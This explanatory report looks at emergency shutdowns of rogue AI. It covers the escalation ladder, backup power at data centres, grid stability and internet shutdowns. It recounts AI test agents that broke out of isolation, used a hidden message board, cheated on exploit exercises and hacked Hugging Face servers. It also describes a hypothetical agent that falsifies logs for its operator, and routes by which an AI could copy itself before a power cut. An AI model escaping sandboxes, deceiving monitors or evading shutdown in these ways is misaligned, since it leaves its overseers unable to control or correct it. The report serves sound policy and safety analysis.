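# Drastic emergency shutdown measures against AI and the danger of self-harming countermeasures

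## What is a drastic emergency shutdown, and when would it be wanted?

A drastic emergency shutdown is an attempt to stop an AI system by shutting down services that people also depend on, such as a region's electricity supply or a country's internet connection. Researchers and governments discuss it as a last resort if an AI system has escaped human control and the ordinary ways of switching it off have failed. The shutdown could fail to stop the AI and still do great harm, because hospitals, water pumps and payment systems run on the same grids and networks. Mostly specialists discussed the subject until it reached the US Congress in July 2026, after AI models belonging to OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, got out of a test environment and broke into another firm's computers.

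### The basic terms

A rogue AI is an AI system that acts outside human control in ways its developers and users did not intend. It doesn't have to be malicious or conscious. For example, a program that breaks into someone's server to cheat on a test would count.

In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a study for the research institute RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) use "loss of control" for cases where human oversight does not adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI and the results are unintended and potentially catastrophic. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, prefers a narrower definition from the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which requires that regaining control be "either extremely costly or impossible". If a developer could stop a runaway system with a few commands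 but has not noticed that it is running away, the RAND definition may cover the case and the narrower one does not. Somani and colleagues also found no clear threshold in AI developers' published safety frameworks for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response.

A kill switch is any mechanism for stopping an AI system quickly. The idea comes from industry, where one big switch can halt every machine in a factory. For AI it is "more of an aspiration than a reality", Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, told Hall in *What even is an AI kill switch?*. Companies can turn off individual servers, but powerful systems run across many machines at once, so no single switch can stop them, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) describes narrow and broad options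 at every level of the technology. An operator can disconnect one chip or an entire data centre, and a network company can block one address or a great many. Broader interventions cause more disruption for everyone else.

A kill switch becomes a drastic shutdown when it affects people who have nothing to do with the AI. Blacking out a city to stop an AI is drastic, while cutting the power to one data centre often isn't. Gruetzemacher sorts responses into three classes of severity, and the most severe includes shutting down power and production while accepting that the collateral damage may itself be catastrophic. Collateral damage means the deaths, injuries and economic losses a measure causes apart from its effect on the AI.

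A self-harming countermeasure does its own side more harm than it prevents, or weakens its own side's defences more than it weakens the threat. Suppose a government shut down the internet to slow an AI that already had copies on machines abroad. The copies would keep running, while the engineers at home hunting for them could no longer share their findings or send out software fixes.

### The ladder of responses

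An emergency shutdown would start with less drastic steps than cutting the power grid. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from the Climate Solutions Lab at Brown University, sets out six steps in order of escalation. It focuses on the United States, but most of the steps would look similar elsewhere.

1. Detection and monitoring. The developer, or the deployer (the firm that puts the model to work), watches for signs of trouble. This fails if the system conceals what it is doing, or if no person is watching closely enough.
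2. Voluntary disconnection. The developer or the cloud provider cuts the system's network access and cancels its credentials, meaning the passwords, tokens and accounts that let it into other systems. An agent may hold credentials that no human knows about, and those stay valid.
3. Shutting down the model. The developer stops the software itself. That achieves little if copies are already running on machines the developer does not control.
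4. Shutting down the facility. Here the data centre's operator has to act, and the operator may be unwilling, out of reach or compromised. A court order could overcome a refusal, though it would take time.
5. Compelled network disconnection. Authorities oblige the companies that carry the site's traffic to cut it off. There may be many such companies, one missed connection is enough to spoil the effort, and the legal powers are untested or fit the purpose badly.
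6. Disconnection from the electrical grid. The utility, the grid operator or the government cuts the supply. Backup power may keep the building running, or the agent may be using computers outside the country.

The grid comes last because it is the least precise of these tools and does the most damage. Colgan and colleagues describe four ways it could come to that. The developer may be unwilling to act, for commercial or legal reasons. It may be unable to act. The system may have turned the developer's credentials and monitoring against it. Or the people responsible may not agree quickly enough that control has been lost.

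The white paper's best point is that these failures are not independent when the adversary is capable, so multiplying their probabilities would wrongly make a failure of every earlier step look remote. An AI system that deceives or coerces the people who would order a shutdown, or feeds them false monitoring data, can cause several of the failures together, and an adversarial system would be trying to do so.

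### An agent on leased hardware

Colgan and colleagues focus on cutting power in a middle range of emergencies, where a moderately dangerous system runs on hardware that someone can identify and no developer can switch off the software. Their case does not rest on a threat to civilisation, because they reason that officials might disregard legal obstacles then.

Their illustration begins with a mid-sized firm that licenses a leading AI model for private use and trains it further for commercial cyber operations. The firm runs the resulting agent on leased capacity in a colocation data centre, where many customers rent space for their computing. The licence governs what the firm may build and sell but gives the original developer no control over the modified agent or the machines it runs on, so the third step of the ladder is unavailable from the start.

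Over several weeks the agent gains unauthorised access to a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems. It creates new credentials for itself under the firm's verified billing account, and soon no complete list of its access exists, which rules out the second step. It starts to extract payments disguised as consulting fees, and it adapts faster than the defenders can respond. Throughout, it gives the firm falsified logs, and the firm's monitoring shows nothing unusual.

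Every element of this story is fairly ordinary. Firms license models and rent server space, and criminals already extort hospitals. The situation is awkward because responsibility is divided. The developer understands the model but cannot reach it, the deployer could reach it but sees a clean record, and the building's operator can shut it down but may have no reason to. Other tenants may also depend on the building, so even a shutdown this small can affect bystanders.

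### The July 2026 incident

Real events have so far been milder, though not by a comfortable margin. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises in finding and exploiting software flaws. It ran them without some of the safeguards on its public products to measure their full capabilities. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of what followed to a research model the company never meant to release, and a smaller part to GPT‑5.6 Sol.

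The agents were many instances of these models, working on separate tasks. They were supposed to have no internet access, and in these tests each was meant to work alone. They got round both restrictions by exploiting flaws in a shared software service, which they also used as a message board. They then searched for answers to the exercises. Some of them reached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and got in using exposed credentials and unknown software flaws. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. In an independent review, the research institute METR counted roughly 700 agents in the attack over six days, according to Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*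 (2026).

The models' aim was narrow. In its first statement on the incident, OpenAI (2026) described them as "hyperfocused" on solving the test, and its later account supports this. Most of the agents already had the correct answer by cheating, but they continued because they had read that the grader would also check how they found it. The grader in OpenAI's version did not check this, so the break-in did not improve their scores.

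Hugging Face and OpenAI each stopped the activity on its own systems. Hugging Face detected the intruder, closed the flaws it had used, rebuilt the affected machines and cancelled the stolen credentials. When it announced this on July 16, it did not know whose AI was responsible. At OpenAI, a security alert on July 19 led staff to begin stopping the ExploitGym runs. They connected the runs to the Hugging Face intrusion the next day, and OpenAI disclosed the link publicly on July 21. It then deactivated and encrypted the research model. Nobody had to cut the power. The model's weights, the numbers that make it up, had never left OpenAI's own computers, and as a last resort someone could have unplugged the machines by hand, as the Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) observed.

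The switch existed, but for weeks nobody saw a reason to press it. In late May, a team inside OpenAI noticed the message board and the forbidden internet access. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call decided that the evaluation could continue. In early July the security team rebuilt the shared service after an outage, which also wiped the message board, and the tests resumed. The agents had a new board by July 8. OpenAI believes that the monitoring it now requires would have alerted its staff more than a day before the breach. That is a judgement in hindsight, but it is consistent with the record, which also shows the weakness at the first step of the ladder.

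Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits AI tools with spotting the attack and with reconstructing more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. Commercial AI services had refused to help with the reconstruction because their safety filters could not distinguish a defender submitting attack code from an attacker. The company instead ran an open-weight model (one that anybody can download and run) on its own machines. A general shutdown that included those machines would have been partly self-harming, because it would have disabled some of the defence.

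Within days, on July 23, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced an "AI Kill Switch Act" that would let the Department of Homeland Security order such shutdowns. Lawmakers had already been worried about the newest models' hacking abilities before the break-in became public, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). The break-in also exposed a gap in the existing arrangements. Large AI companies had agreed to show the US authorities new tools before release, but that commitment was voluntary and, as DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) noted, could not stop a product still in testing. In Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, complained more broadly that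 no law guaranteed that the companies could shut down their own systems when something went wrong.

Anthropic, a rival developer, then reviewed its own tests and found three cases since April in which its Claude models had entered outside companies' systems without permission. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages* calls both these incidents and OpenAI's "warning shots", while acknowledging that they differed considerably. Claude had internet access because an outside vendor had mistakenly left it available, not because Claude had broken out.

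### Three cases

"Pulling the plug" can therefore mean very different things, depending on where the AI is and who can reach it.

In July 2026 the developer could still stop its own system. Speed and attention matter most in such a case, and a regional blackout would only do harm. Much of what people call a kill switch is meant for this situation and involves the developer ending some processes, canceling some accounts and isolating some servers.

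The agent on leased hardware is at a known site, beyond its developer's reach. Cutting it off may still be physically easy. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at RAND, told Hall that a local cut-off is "probably technically trivial. You literally unplug a cable." Colgan and colleagues would not dispute this, but they are concerned about how long it would take to get a lawful order to the person at the site, if that person will not act without one. Cutting the electricity is most plausibly wanted in this case, and ideally only one building would lose power. The measure becomes drastic if the authorities cannot isolate the building, or do not know which of several buildings to isolate.

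The hardest case is an AI that has copied itself around the world, because few options are left by then. Vermeer called a global cut-off "an almost impossible thing to do". In a November 2025 paper for RAND, Vermeer examined three ways to try: a worldwide internet shutdown, specialised AI tools that would hunt the rogue system, and a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse (HEMP), the burst from a nuclear explosion far above the ground that can damage electronics and power grids.

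An incident can also pass from one case to another. Running a finished model takes far less computing power than training it, so a copy could run in many more places than could have produced it, and those places are smaller and harder to see. While a court considers an order against one data centre, the agent may be copying itself to others, a danger that Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026) drew from the white paper. Colgan and colleagues concede that some agents already seem able to move rapidly to almost any device, and that cutting the power is unlikely to work against those. As an AI spreads, people therefore want drastic measures more, even though each new copy makes those measures less likely to succeed.

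### Solar geoengineering as a comparison

Another field has worked on a similar last resort for about two decades. Geoengineering is deliberate intervention in the Earth system to lessen climate change, and its supporters increasingly offer it as a "potential emergency remedy", according to Carnegie Endowment's *Geoengineering* (2025). One branch, solar geoengineering, would reflect a small share of sunlight back to space, usually with fine particles that aircraft would release in the stratosphere. Volcanic eruptions have shown that such particles can cool the planet. After Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines erupted in 1991, the haze from its sulphur lowered global temperatures by roughly half a degree Celsius for a year or two.

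A layer of particles is attractive because it would start to cool the Earth within months, whereas cuts in emissions take decades to noticeably affect global temperatures. But it would leave the carbon dioxide in the air, and the particles would fall out within a year or two, so someone would have to keep replacing them. A sudden stop could bring the suppressed warming back fast, which researchers call termination shock. The cooling would also affect every country, including those that had never agreed to it, and it might shift rainfall in ways that helped some and hurt others.

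A drastic shutdown of AI would likewise be quick, come after better options had failed, and affect people who had no say in it. The older debate is therefore useful, because its participants have already worked through who may act alone and whether having a remedy makes people careless about prevention. But every lesson AI policy takes from that debate is limited, because a rogue AI, unlike the climate, might plan against the people trying to control it. It might falsify the data they use to monitor it or persuade an official not to sign a shutdown order.

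How much this matters depends on the kind of emergency. Gruetzemacher distinguishes adversarial loss of control, in which an AI works against the response and adapts to it, from accidental loss of control, such as when many automated systems drive one another into a spiral faster than people can intervene. An accidental spiral ends once somebody breaks the links between the systems, and the lessons of climate policy may carry over fairly well to such cases. An adversarial AI can study the shutdown plan beforehand and place copies of itself where the plan does not reach.

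## Can cutting the power stop an AI at a known site?

Cutting grid power to a building where an AI is running may not stop it. Companies that build data centres spend heavily on equipment that keeps the machines running when the grid fails, and that equipment works the same way whether a storm or a deliberate cut causes the outage.

### How a data centre gets its power

The site's power normally comes from the grid. A high-voltage line feeds a substation near the site, transformers lower the voltage, and the current passes through an uninterruptible power supply (UPS) on its way to the servers. The UPS stores energy and switches to it almost instantly when the incoming voltage drops.

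The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the reliability rules for the continent's grid. NERC's *Incident Review*, published in January 2025, describes three common designs for short-term backup power. Some sites have central units of 2 to 5 megawatts (MW), each with a bank of batteries. Others put a small battery unit of 3 to 4 kilowatts in every rack of servers. The third design uses a heavy flywheel, which keeps generating electricity as it slows down while a clutch connects a diesel engine. None of these stores energy for long. Operators usually size the batteries for minutes, because they only need to bridge a momentary disturbance or, in a full outage, the gap until a backup generator starts.

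After that the site depends on its generators, which have to run the cooling as well as the servers. Most operators use diesel, according to Uptime Institute's *Energy crisis elevates the importance of fuel management* (2026). Each generator typically produces 2 to 4 MW, and large sites usually have hundreds of them. Latitude Media's *The data center boom is a diesel generator boom* reports that an Amazon data centre in Manassas, Virginia, has 93. Diesel is still cheaper than batteries, since a generator costs about $1,000 per kilowatt and a battery system that lasts only four hours costs about $1,300.

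A utility cannot cut the power to a site that generates all its own electricity, and a growing number of sites plan to depend on the grid very little or not at all. Occam Edge, an infrastructure risk analysis firm, tracks 12 projects whose main supply will be on site, with a combined announced capacity of about 10,600 MW, according to Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026). Gaffney's *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus* describes how Elon Musk's AI company already uses dozens of temporary gas turbines to power the expansion of its Colossus complex.

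Private power plants do break down. Fortune's *AI's volatile power demand is damaging its own data centers* (2026) reports that turbines at Colossus developed cracks and that the site added batteries to smooth the power swings that strain them. Axios reported that the gas turbines at a small off-grid data centre in Virginia went down for 24 hours in July 2026. Even without the grid, the site had a backup supply and switched to diesel.

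### What happens when the grid supply fails

Northern Virginia has one of the world's densest clusters of data centres, and its grid has tested their backup systems several times since 2024.

On July 10, 2024, a transmission line's lightning protection device failed. The line's automatic controls repeatedly tried to reconnect it, causing six voltage dips in 82 seconds, each shorter than a tenth of a second. Many data centres have controls that count such dips. Three within a minute will typically move the site to backup power until somebody switches it back by hand. About 1,500 MW of demand left the grid, and roughly 1,260 MW of that stayed off for hours. NERC found that the data centres had disconnected themselves and that the utility's equipment had disconnected none of the demand. The number of data centres was 60 according to Data Center Dynamics' *Virginia narrowly avoided power cuts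 when 60 data centers dropped off*, and about 70 according to Blunt and Hiller (2026), *A New Threat to Power Grids*. On February 17, 2025, another line fault sent about 40 data centres to backup power, and the grid again lost some 1,500 MW of demand.

The largest event so far came on July 22, 2026. *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) presents preliminary findings from PJM, which runs the grid across much of the eastern United States, and Dominion, the local utility. At 7:56 a.m., a cable pulled free of its fitting on a 230-kilovolt line. Data centres drawing 2,970 MW switched to backup within half a minute. This raised the voltage on the grid, which caused a second group, drawing 1,099 MW, to disconnect. PJM puts the overall drop at about 3,800 MW. The customers returned to the grid within 30 minutes.

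In all of these cases the wider grid stayed up and the sites could return to it, so they are good evidence that the switch to backup works but weak evidence of how long a site can last. A better test came in the summer of 2025, when a fire knocked out a substation in Loudoun County, Virginia, and the data centres it served lost their supply. The state's environmental regulator told The BayNet that they ran on backup power for "several days". Inside Climate News' *Virginia Regulators Weigh Expanded Use of Data Center’s Polluting Generators* also reported the fire and the switch to diesel. However, nobody was trying to stop the machines, and fuel trucks could still reach the sites.

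### A 100-megawatt site, hour by hour

Suppose a utility disconnects a data centre that draws 100 MW and has the usual diesel backup. Batteries take over at once, and generators carry the load within minutes. At the generator sizes Latitude Media gives, the site would need 25 to 50 of them, plus some spares.

How long the generators run depends on how much fuel they have. Large diesel generators burn about 73 gallons per megawatt per hour at full load, according to Enchanted Rock's *Refueling Diesel*. For 100 MW, that is 7,300 gallons an hour, or about 175,000 gallons a day. Kelly's *The Diesel Dilemma Series* describes 48 hours of fuel on site as typical, which for 100 MW is about 350,000 gallons (1.3 million litres). If the power were cut at noon on Monday and no fuel arrived, the servers would stop around noon on Wednesday.

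Two days is only a rule of thumb. A BloombergNEF analyst said there was no consensus on how many hours of backup power a site needs, according to e-mc2.gr's *Data Centers’ Use of Diesel Generators for Backup Power Is Commonplace*. The analyst said some business leaders were considering 50 to 100 hours because the Texas grid operator's rules on large customers are changing. With 100 hours of backup, the site would last into Friday afternoon.

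Refuelling would keep the 100-MW site running for longer. Enchanted Rock's *The Diesel Dilemma Series* estimates that delivering 1.75 million gallons would take 219 trucks, each carrying about 8,000 gallons. At that load, the site would need about 22 trucks a day, or nearly one an hour. Enchanted Rock has a reason to make diesel look impractical, because it sells competing gas generators. But *The Fuel Equation Behind Data Center Reliability*, from the fuel supplier Mansfield Energy, gives almost the same answer. It estimates that all of Northern Virginia would need 40 trucks an hour for 4,140 MW, which is equivalent to about 23 trucks a day for 100 MW.

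Bringing in a truckload of fuel every hour would be inconvenient but manageable. If the authorities cut power only to this site, the surrounding roads, depots and pumps would still work. In a regional blackout, hospitals and emergency services often get fuel first, and Enchanted Rock describes a scenario in which a data centre receives only half its deliveries. Even then, two days of stored fuel would last four.

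The arithmetic also assumes that the whole site keeps running, but a rogue agent may need only a small part of it. If the operator, or an agent with control of the building's systems, turned off everything except 10 MW of servers and cooling, the same fuel could last up to 20 days. The actual time would be shorter because a site can't necessarily move fuel freely between its tanks, but the agent could still run much longer than the site's normal business could.

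### The white paper's failure modes

Colgan and colleagues identify five ways an order to cut a site's electricity could fail. One is backup power, and the others include the difficulty of physically locating the agent and several legal and institutional uncertainties. Their white paper cites two recent events in which on-site power kept data centres running after they lost the grid, and the Virginia record supports this point. The paper concludes that the grid is "at best a weak backstop", and that if private firms won't act voluntarily, the realistic route to a shutdown is through the courts.

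Finding the hardware can be difficult. Feldgoise and colleagues write that before ordering any shutdown, officials would have to know where the incident is coming from, which measure would stop it with the least disruption, who controls that measure and how to reach them, and how to check that it worked. Hugging Face could not tell whose AI had broken into its systems, and an outside agency could have just as much trouble finding a few racks of leased servers in a building with many tenants.

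Even when officials have the right building, they may not know what powers it. Hale (2026) reports in *New Jersey hits data center powering Microsoft Copilot with $1m fine* that the state fined a data centre in Vineland $1 million after a drone exposed 62 gas generators it had secretly installed. *Data Centers in PJM Grid Can Rely Solely on Generators*, from e-mc2.gr, reports that operators in Virginia don't have to tell the environmental regulator when they run their generators, so after a recent winter storm the regulator could not say how many had run.

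Draft NERC rules would help somewhat. Wharton noted that they would require the owners and operators of computing sites to register if the site draws at least 50 MW and connects at 100 kilovolts or more. Such a register would cover the 100-MW site above but miss many of the smaller sites where a copy of a finished model could run.

Some obstacles to cutting the power come from deliberate policy. During a heatwave in July 2026, the US Department of Energy told data centres on the East Coast to use their backup generators so that residents could have more grid power for air conditioning (Hale, 2026, *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*). It had also allowed data centres in PJM's region to run on generators alone during cold weather. These measures are sensible for the grid, but they also give large AI sites practice at running without it.

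Heatmap noted that the legal rules for the grid don't provide for disconnecting an industrial site urgently, or for a computing facility that could harm people thousands of miles away. Authority over the grid supply also doesn't extend to a site's generators. Vantage Data Centers ran a site in Virginia on backup generators for almost 24 hours after a power failure, apparently in the same July episode that Axios described. When a resident complained, the head of the state's environmental regulator replied that the agency had "no regulatory authority to stop these actions", Northern Virginia Magazine reported. The dispute was about air pollution, and a regulator dealing with a rogue AI might find other powers, but it would have to find them quickly.

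### Three ways to turn off the machines

The operator, the utility and the government could each turn off the power, with very different results.

| Action | What loses power | Speed | Does backup power matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator switches off its own machines | Anything from one server to the whole site | Seconds or minutes after the decision | No, because the operator controls the batteries and generators too |
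| A utility disconnects one site | The grid supply to the whole building, other tenants included | Quick to carry out, but the servers may run for two days or more | Yes, it starts automatically |
| A government blacks out a region | Every home and business without its own supply | Quick or slow, depending on the plan, and the same two days or more at the site | Yes, though refuelling becomes harder |

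The operator's switch is both the most precise and the fastest measure, so the other two measures are hard to justify while anyone at the site will cooperate. Its one weakness is that somebody has to know which machines to turn off, or be willing to turn off all of them.

Disconnection by the utility is less precise, because a breaker at the substation cuts power to a neighbouring tenant's servers as well as the rogue agent's. It also takes longer to stop the computing, even though the utility might open the breaker within minutes of agreeing to do so.

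A regional blackout looks like a poor way to stop an AI, because a large data centre has some of the best backup power of any building in its region. Homes and shops would lose power at once, and mobile phone masts and small offices would follow as their batteries ran out. For the first two days, the blackout would mostly hamper people, including some who might be hunting for the agent, while its servers kept running. Even without counting the deaths it would cause, this is close to a textbook self-harming countermeasure.

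A blackout of Northern Virginia would also have effects well beyond the region. Dominion says that the two main clusters of data centres there process 70% of the world's internet traffic. Such estimates are hard to check, but even if the true share is half that, the region would be a bad place to test whether cutting the power works.

### Why losing large customers can destabilise a grid

Cutting off a very large amount of computing at once could also leave the grid with too much power, a danger that is easy to miss because people usually worry about shortages.

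A grid stores very little electricity, so power stations have to produce almost exactly what customers use at each moment. American generators spin in step to produce current that alternates 60 times a second (60 hertz). If a large part of the demand suddenly vanishes, the turbines meet less resistance, so they speed up and the frequency rises. The voltage also rises, because less power is flowing through the lines. Power stations then have to cut their output within seconds, and Power Magazine points out that this burden falls on the generating companies, not the data centres that caused it.

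The surplus can trigger further disconnections, because equipment all over the grid disconnects itself when voltage or frequency moves too far from normal. If more customers disconnect, the surplus grows. This happened on a small scale in July 2026, when the disconnection of the first data centres caused a second group to disconnect. If power stations disconnect, the surplus can turn into a shortage, which can spread into a blackout.

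The grid coped that time. Total demand in PJM's area fell from 99,984 MW to 96,205 MW in about a minute, and the frequency peaked at 60.092 hertz. PJM reported that operators reduced generation and brought the system back within its limits in nine minutes, when the requirement is 30. The 2024 event had moved the frequency about half as far. But NERC warned that these events are growing, and that planners have traditionally prepared for suddenly losing a big power station, not big customers. Customers who all reconnect at once can also cause trouble, so operators want them to return gradually.

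This matters for a shutdown order only when the load being cut is large. One 100-MW site is about a thousandth of PJM's demand that morning, so losing it would barely affect the grid. The data centres in the two Northern Virginia clusters have maximum loads totalling about 6,400 MW, some 1.7 times the July drop, although the two clusters don't necessarily peak together. With an hour's notice before disconnecting them all, PJM could lower generation to match, and the cut would probably be manageable. A panicked order to cut everything immediately might accidentally black out the region while the data centres kept running on diesel generators.

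Federal regulators have ordered NERC to submit a first set of standards for large computing sites by December 31, 2026. Requirements to stay connected through minor disturbances, which should prevent many accidental disconnections, will come only in 2027. A deliberate disconnection would still need a plan agreed with the grid operator beforehand.

### Testing the best case

A power cut is most likely to work against the kind of agent that Colgan and colleagues imagine, which is moderately capable, runs on leased servers at a known site, and can't set itself up elsewhere faster than people can detect it and issue an order.

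Suppose officials have found the building, obtained an order and persuaded the utility to open its breaker. The agent can still run for about 48 hours, and if it can read the building's power data, it can tell that someone is trying to stop it. If the model's files come to one terabyte, the agent could copy them elsewhere over a ten-gigabit connection in under 15 minutes. It would also need suitable computers at the other end. A moderately capable agent may not have them, but it would have two days to look. Officials therefore need to cut the network connections before the power. Doing so stops the agent from harming anybody outside, which achieves most of what the power cut is meant to do.

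The usefulness of a power cut also depends on why the operator hasn't acted. If falsified logs have deceived the firm, a phone call from investigators with evidence could work much faster than waiting for the generators to run out of fuel. If the operator refuses to cooperate, it can order more fuel, and the authorities would have to turn back the trucks. But police who can block the gate can probably also go inside with an engineer and switch off the machines. Cutting the power works best if the operator is absent, because nobody would order more fuel and the generators would eventually stop. It is unclear how often nobody in a 100-MW building can be reached.

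In the white paper's own example, the agent has also broken into utilities, so the order to disconnect might have to pass through computers that the agent can read or alter. A crew could still open a switch by hand at the substation, which takes longer but doesn't depend on the software. This is the best argument for keeping electricity on the list at all, since an agent may be able to falsify a log or restore a cancelled password, but it can't run without power.

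A power cut is useful as a supporting measure once the site's network connection has been cut and if someone is monitoring fuel deliveries, but it is a poor substitute for having a person at the site. It would work fastest against a site with little or no backup power. A server room in an ordinary office, for example, may have a few minutes of battery and no generator, but officials are least likely to find sites like these.

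## Can an AI that has spread worldwide be stopped?

Once an AI system has working copies in many countries, no government can reach all the machines it runs on, and a measure that affected all those machines at once would also affect everyone else. No tool available today looks likely to stop such a system reliably. Vermeer (2025) reached this conclusion for RAND in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, after examining three measures the United States might take alone and at short notice: closing the internet, setting off nuclear explosions in space to damage electronics, and releasing other AI programs to fight the rogue one.

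Vermeer considers only the worst emergencies, in which an AI has spread around the globe or soon will, has worked its way into important systems, can keep running without people to maintain its machines, and has goals that threaten people on a large scale. Nobody has seen such an AI, but models have become much better at copying themselves when testers tell them to. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) notes that scores on the UK AI Security Institute's tests of this ability rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, although the institute saw no model try to copy itself spontaneously.

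### Closing the internet

The internet consists of many thousands of separately run networks that carry one another's traffic. It has no central off switch, and so many spare paths that traffic can usually go around a failure. A government that wanted to shut it down could interfere with the routing system, which finds paths between networks, or with the name system, which lets people type a name instead of a numeric address. It could also attack the buildings and cables that carry the traffic.

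Internet routing depends on the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP), a shared set of rules by which each network announces its blocks of addresses to its neighbours, which pass the announcements on. If a network withdraws its announcements, the rest of the world loses the path to it, even though every cable is intact. Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI* notes that a BGP error caused Facebook's massive outage in 2021.

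A company can take only itself off the internet this way. To make most of the internet unreachable, nearly all of the largest backbone carriers would have to withdraw their routes at about the same time. Nobody publishes a definitive list of those carriers, and Vermeer believes most of them are outside the United States. Other networks' monitoring systems would detect the change and might automatically reverse it or filter it out. Even if the withdrawal worked, a capable AI might set up new routes through smaller networks that it controlled.

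The domain name system (DNS), the directory that matches web addresses to numerical ones, may be an easier target because it is more centralised. At the top are 13 root servers, each a large group of machines sharing one identity, with about 2,000 machines in total. Twelve organisations run them. Nine have their headquarters in the United States, and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan, which are all friendly to the United States. Washington would still need control of all 12, and their changes would have to reach every machine quickly.

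Most lookups would still work at first, because computers all over the internet keep temporary copies of the answers, and many network administrators keep a copy of the root directory. Vermeer expects most lookups to fail after about a day. This resilience was demonstrated on a small scale on December 23, 2025, when unknown parties flooded ten of the 13 root identities with junk traffic that peaked at over a terabit per second. According to the Root Server Operators' *December 2025 DDoS against multiple DNS root servers* (2026), some lookups were slightly slower, but nobody is known to have reported a visible error. However, the attack lasted less than ten minutes, so it provides little evidence about a shutdown that outlasts the stored copies.

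An AI may not need the domain name system, which Vermeer calls "a solution to a human problem", because software can store numeric addresses and use them directly. Shutting off the root servers for a week would come close to a self-harming countermeasure, since most people would lose the web and email while a well-prepared AI might keep communicating.

The third approach is to physically disconnect the internet. Networks exchange traffic at more than 1,000 active internet exchange points. Undersea cables, of which more than 600 are in use or planned, carry about 99% of the traffic between continents. Disconnecting everything would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites and almost unanimous agreement between governments, and Vermeer considers it impossible in any useful amount of time. Closing only the 10 to 20 busiest exchange points and some key groups of cables could disrupt most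 traffic. But the remaining traffic would continue, more slowly, over satellites and the private links and cables that large technology companies have built.

A slower internet would still hinder an AI somewhat. Gruetzemacher, who peer-reviewed the RAND paper, points out that a shutdown doesn't have to be complete to be disruptive, though the AI would probably go on spreading. How much a slowdown helps depends on what the AI is sending. A one-terabyte model that takes under 15 minutes to copy over a ten-gigabit connection would take more than nine days over a ten-megabit one, but a short message between existing copies would arrive almost instantly on either. A partial shutdown is therefore better at slowing an AI's spread than at preventing its copies from working together, so it would be most useful early on.

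All three approaches might contain the AI, but none would remove it from any machine. People would have to do that afterwards, in many countries at once and without the internet to coordinate the work.

### What Egypt and Iran managed

Governments have shut down the internet within their own borders many times, some of them very thoroughly. This was easier because almost all of their countries' international traffic passed through a few gateways that the state controlled, and nobody has that kind of control over the global internet.

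Egypt's government cut the country off from the internet almost completely in 2011, during the protests that brought down President Hosni Mubarak. Dainotti, Squarcella and colleagues, in *Analysis of Country-wide Internet Outages Caused by Censorship*, reconstructed the events from routing records and other traffic data. At 8 p.m. GMT on January 27, the rest of the world could see 2,928 blocks of Egyptian addresses. Shortly after 10 p.m., about 2,500 of them disappeared within 20 minutes, and by 11:30 only 176, or 6%, were left. When the government restored access five days later, more than 2,500 came back in under half an hour.

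The method needed no special technology. According to a summary of the research by Lantern, which makes anti-censorship software, all of Egypt's undersea cables connected to the rest of the country through a single building that the state telephone company controlled. But one provider, whose customers included the stock exchange and the National Bank of Egypt, stayed online for several more days before its routes disappeared too.

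The Egyptian shutdown is unusually relevant to a rogue AI because it also affected malicious software that had already spread to many machines. Many Egyptian computers were infected with Conficker, a worm that searches for new machines to infect by trying random addresses. Some of them kept sending out probes throughout the shutdown, because a few routes had survived and some networks could still send data but not receive it. Other computers belonged to a botnet, a group of hijacked machines that take orders from a common controller. These apparently lost contact with their controller. When the connection returned, they joined a worldwide scan that the rest of the botnet had already begun.

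The shutdown therefore interrupted orders from abroad, but it didn't clean the infected machines, so its effect on the botnet ended as soon as the country reconnected. A shutdown might affect a rogue AI even less, because each copy of a capable AI could make its own plans while cut off, whereas botnet machines are useless without instructions.

Iran's two national internet shutdowns in 2026 lasted much longer. The first began on January 8, during mass protests, and continued until late that month. The second began at the end of February, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and the government started to restore access only on May 26. *A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran* (Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka, 2026) describes the second as the longest on record in Iran.

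Iran has two international gateways, and a state company owns the one that carries most of the traffic. In 2026 the company left most of its routes in place and discarded the traffic that arrived. Madory (2026) reports in *From Stealth Blackout to Whitelisting* that the country's traffic fell almost to zero in a little over two hours that January. Madory explains that withdrawing the routes, as Egypt did, would have made the whole country unreachable. By keeping them, the Iranian authorities could let selected users through while blocking everyone else.

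The second cut was nearly complete. Cloudflare (2026), which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, saw Iranian traffic fall to well under 1% of its earlier level. Daily scans of the internet normally found about 935,000 Iranian machines, but only 10,000 to 11,000 in late March and early April. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka found that the networks still reachable through the state gateway included the core of the mobile phone system, the state's backbone and the gateway's own equipment. Some other networks that appeared to stay online had links through foreign carriers that bypassed the gateway. Activists had also spent years smuggling in terminals for the satellite internet service Starlink, though the government jammed it in some cities.

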